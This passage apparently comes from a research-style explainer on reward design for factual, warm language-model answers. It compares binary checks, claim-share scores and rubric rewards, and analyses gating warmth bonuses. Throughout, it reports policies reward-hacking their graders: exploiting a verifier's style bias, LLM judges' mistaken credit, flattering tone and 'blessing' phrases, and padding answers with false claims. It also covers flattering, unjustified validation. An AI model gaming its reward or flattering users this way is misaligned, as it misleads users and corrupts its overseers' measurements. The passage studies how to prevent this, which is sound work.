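Rewarding only the share of supported claims did not make these answers less detailed. The "+ 1" in the formula may have helped, because it gives an answer with one correct claim only 0.5 and an answer with ten correct claims 0.91. However, the answers were not relevant enough, and rewarding detail made this worse. Adding a term for the LLM judge's overall preference fixed the problem, so the researchers' main model uses that term and leaves out the detail term. But an LLM judge's preference can also depend on tone, so this term could bring back a reward for warmth.

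Using a share also gives every claim equal weight. An answer that wrongly recommends antibiotics but adds nine true statements about colds scores 9/11, or 0.82, on the first term, while the correct answer "No. Antibiotics won't shorten a cold" scores only 0.5.

### One mark for the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The padded answer about antibiotics therefore scores 0, and the short correct one scores 1.

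The researchers compared it with two other rewards on Qwen3-8B. The error columns give the share of wrong claims in long answers and the share of wrong answers to short questions. AlpacaEval measures how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Reward | Errors, long answers | Errors, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
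| LLM judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Training on the judge's overall rating increased errors in long answers. The binary check reduced errors most, and answer quality barely changed.

The policy said less, but most of what it left out was wrong. Its biographies fell from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, "I don't know" earns the same reward as a correct answer. After training, the policy gave that reply to 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

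The binary reward doesn't distinguish an informative answer from an empty one. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model kept the answers informative. With a penalty strength of 0.001, one policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the strength prevented this. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training early if a model's score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

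This check shows the verifier the whole answer, including its tone, unlike a claim-by-claim check. In one variant, the researchers had the verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. The policy then learned to exploit the verifier's bias towards certain styles. The rating was supposed to cover only facts, so this is evidence that style can leak into an LLM judge's factuality rating, although the styles may not have been warm ones. A yes-or-no verdict is harder to exploit because making a slightly better impression doesn't raise the reward unless it changes the verdict.

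### Rubric rewards

A rubric can cover qualities that a search for sources cannot. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts. An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and one version of the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A rubric for the question about the cold might look like this:

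| Criterion | Weight | Correct, plain | Wrong, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics won't shorten a cold | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains that viruses cause colds | 0.7 | No | No |
| Avoids encouraging antibiotic use | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Acknowledges that the user feels unwell | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.66** | **0.10** |

Here warmth has a visible weight, and a developer can raise it for a distressed user or remove it for a maths problem.

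The version that worked best in the experiments replaced this formula with a single rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after seeing the whole rubric, so tone could again affect the result. On 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, a policy trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on the judge's rating without a rubric. Much of the gain came from access to a reference answer. Training on ratings made with a reference answer but no rubric gave 31.7%, and training with rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%.

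### Whether single criteria keep tone out

A judge given a narrow question still makes mistakes, and the model being trained learns to exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the judges used in training with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, while a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited about 5% of each.

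The researchers then looked at the criteria that a policy had newly learned to satisfy, according to its training judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, the share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Most of these errors look like careless matching of content. In 36% of cases the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it treated something implied or missing as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. This does not rule out an influence of tone, because the researchers asked a language model for the structural reason behind each error, and the resulting categories could not show whether the judge was more lenient with friendly or confident answers.

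Other studies also suggest that style affects such judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list a flattering tone among the tricks that earlier rubric-trained systems learned. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five LLM judges clearly preferred answers with markdown to plain versions with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. These were overall preferences, so they don't show whether style affects a judge's marks on a single criterion such as correctness.

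An answer can be inaccurate even if every criterion is marked accurately. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare a medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 0.85 for factual correctness.

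The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% covered faults to avoid, including factual errors. This gave the policy an incentive to say too much, and its answers grew longer during training and contained more wrong claims.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe how a generic criterion such as "well-organized" can encourage a policy to open every answer with a bulleted summary. They leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick is always rewarded. Late in training on science questions, policies trained with half the criteria removed averaged 57.4% under a stronger judge, compared with 50.4% without the method. Both had peaked near 70%, so the method slowed the decline but did not stop it.

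### Rewriting answers neutrally before grading

A language model can also hide tone from a judge by first rewriting every answer in the same style. The judge grades the rewrite, and a separate score can measure warmth in the original.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested a version of this on self-preference, the tendency of LLM judges to favour their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in a shared style, either "attractive" or "humorous". With the attractive style, a measure of self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. Style therefore seems to account for part of the bias, and the rest may come from content. Even a shared style that is not neutral can reduce the bias, because it only has to make the answers sound alike.

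*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) goes further by having the rewriter express two competing answers in the style of a language model's own reply to the question, so that they differ only in the essential point. This method suits short answers that each make one claim, but it would remove the explanation from a long answer along with the tone.

Rewriting can also remove content that looks like style. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) rewrites sentences from peer reviews to hide whether a person or an AI wrote them. Its instructions ask the rewriter to preserve the critique fully while deleting all modal hedges. A stricter version also turns recommendations into statements of fact, so advice to add ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) becomes a statement that the reviewed paper has none. These rules may suit a test of authorship, but in a factual reward, deleting hedges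 would leave the policy with no reason to express the right degree of certainty.

The rewriter can also make the opposite mistake and correct errors in the answer. It might change a claim that antibiotics "will shorten a cold" to "won't shorten a cold", and the judge would then give the false original full marks. When Feuer and colleagues had a language model change the style of answers, their prompt included the instruction "Do not correct factual errors you encounter." In the tests of RATE, GPT-4o corrected typos without being asked, which suggests that the risk is real.

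A developer could guard against both problems by extracting the claims, with their hedges, from the original and the rewrite, and rejecting any rewrite whose claims or hedges differ. Removing formatting doesn't need this check, because a simple program can delete bold type and bullet points without changing a word.

### Adding warmth back

A weighted sum is the obvious way to combine separate fact and warmth scores, but it can rank a warm wrong answer above a plain correct one even when the fact checker scores the correct one higher. Suppose the correct answer has a fact score of 0.55 and a warmth score of 0, while the wrong answer has 0.45 and 1. With a weight of 1 on facts and 0.4 on warmth, the correct answer's reward is 0.55 and the wrong answer's is 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85.

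A weighted sum ranks two answers correctly only if the difference in their fact scores is larger than the weight times the difference in warmth. In this example, the weight would have to be below 0.1. A pair with closer fact scores would need an even smaller weight, so no fixed weight works for every pair. Multiplying the scores doesn't solve the problem either, because if full warmth raises the fact score by 40%, the wrong answer gets 0.63 and still ranks first.

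Wang, Hao and colleagues ran an experiment much like this example. They trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric score and added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a "blessing" phrase. On HealthBench, the policy was exploiting the bonus by about step 68. Its final score was 43.2%, compared with 47.4% for a policy trained without the bonus and 42.8% before any training, so the bonus cancelled most of the benefit of training. However, HealthBench scores measure more than accuracy. The result also did not repeat on a set of instruction-following tasks, where the policy never exploited the bonus. The researchers suggest that such phrases were too rare there for training to reinforce them.

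Warmth can also affect the reward without a separate warmth score. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual checklist with a score from an ordinary preference reward model, to keep answers readable and appealing. If that model scores warmer answers higher, the total reward will favour warmth too, even if the checklist ignores tone.

A gate is a safer combination. It pays for warmth only when the fact score is above a threshold, here 0.5:

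r = fact score + 0.4 × warmth, if the fact score is above 0.5
r = fact score, otherwise

The correct plain answer now gets 0.55 and the wrong warm one 0.45. A correct warm answer would get 0.95, so the reward still favors warmth among correct answers.

### When the checker makes a mistake

The gate depends on the checker being accurate near the threshold. If the checker scores a warm but wrong answer at 0.51 instead of 0.45, that answer passes the gate and gets the whole bonus.

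| Method | Correct, plain | Wrong, warm |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Gate, accurate checker | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Gate, wrong answer's fact score too high by 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Random errors are enough to cause this. Suppose the checker's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The wrong warm answer then passes the gate 31% of the time, and its average reward is about 0.45 + 0.31 × 0.4 = 0.57, slightly more than the correct plain answer's 0.55.

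Best-of-n selection makes the problem worse because it favors wrong answers that the checker misses. With eight warm but wrong candidates and independent checker errors, at least one will pass the check 95% of the time and almost certainly beat a correct plain answer.

Leakage in the checker is more damaging than random error. If a warm tone always adds 0.06 to the fact score, the wrong warm answer always passes, and an error that would have mattered little by itself adds a further 0.4.

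Raising the threshold blocks more wrong answers but also more correct ones. At 0.7, with the same random errors, the wrong answer passes less than 1% of the time, but an equally warm correct answer with a true fact score of 0.55 passes only 7% of the time. This leaves the policy little incentive to be warm.

The gate also needs to test whether the reply answers the question. "I'm so sorry you're feeling rough. I really hope you feel better soon!" contradicts no source, so a binary check would give it 1 and the gate would add the warmth bonus. The reply would then score higher than "No. Antibiotics won't shorten a cold", which gets 1 with no bonus. A score based on the share of supported claims avoids this problem, since a reply without claims scores 0.

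### What checking costs

An ordinary reward model scores an answer in one pass and needs no documents. Claim checking is much slower. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut to under five seconds by running many steps in parallel. Their checker needed 32 high-end GPUs, in addition to the 40 used to train the policy and generate its answers. They cite an estimate that human checking costs $4 per long answer, which would come to roughly $64,000 for the approximately 4,000 prompts, with four answers each, used in their training.

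The binary check takes less compute because it evaluates the whole answer once instead of checking each claim separately. Chen, Asai and colleagues also collected the documents for each prompt before training began. Their system processed answers two to four times as fast as one using VeriScore.

Rubric grading needs no search, and one call to a judge can cover every criterion. Better judges are expensive, though. The stronger judge in Yang, Guo and colleagues' experiments cost about 20 times as much as the one they used for training, so they used it only for periodic checks. Neutral rewriting adds at least one more call per answer, plus the work of checking that the rewrite kept the original claims.

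### Questions without a checkable answer

Fact-checking rewards work only for responses that contain facts to check. Chen, Asai and colleagues selected prompts that called for verifiable information and discarded any for which they found fewer than three documents. This selection excludes questions such as whether family is important, and many requests for personal advice.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes extending reinforcement learning to these tasks as the more demanding use of rubric rewards. For the user panicking about a presentation, a rubric could include criteria for acknowledging the stress and offering a practical next step, neither of which depends on a source.

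Disputes between people are harder to handle this way. "You were right to be angry" contradicts no document, so it would pass a fact gate and the tone score would reward its warmth, even if the user had behaved badly. A rubric could penalize unjustified validation, but whoever writes the criterion must first decide who was in the wrong. The developer could also switch off the warmth bonus for these prompts to remove the incentive to flatter, but that would also remove the incentive to be kind.
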